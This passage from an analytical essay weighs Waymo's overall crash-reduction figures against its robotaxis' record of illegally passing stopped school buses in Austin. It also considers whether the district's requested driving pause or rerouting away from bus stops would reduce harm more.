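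If the only choice were between 40,000 deaths and 10,000, refusing the option with fewer deaths would be hard to defend, and Koopman's example mainly shows that the public might refuse it anyway. But he also describes a fault that engineers could find and fix, or that an operator could avoid by keeping cars away from schools. Someone who cares only about net harm would also want the fault fixed or avoided. The two views conflict only where removing the hot spot would cause more deaths than it prevents.

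Waymo's data show fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark for the broad groups most at risk outside cars: 93% fewer involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. But "pedestrians" is far too broad a category to reveal a danger to children getting off buses, and the injury figures don't include incidents without a collision.

It is also unclear whether the robotaxis are worse than people at this. Austin has issued more than 7,000 citations for passing its buses, including 24 to Waymo by January. A police official there said that about 98% of the drivers cited in the first semester didn't get a second citation. That figure is relevant to whether drivers learn from a mistake, but it doesn't compare violation rates, because a fleet covers far more miles than any one driver.

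The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until its cars obeyed the law, and Waymo refused. By Waymo's figures for Austin, each million miles that human drivers took over would add about 2.7 injury crashes, or about half that if nearly half the robotaxis' miles there are empty, as in California. The pause might well have hurt more people than it protected. Routing cars away from bus stops while children were boarding would have cut far fewer miles.
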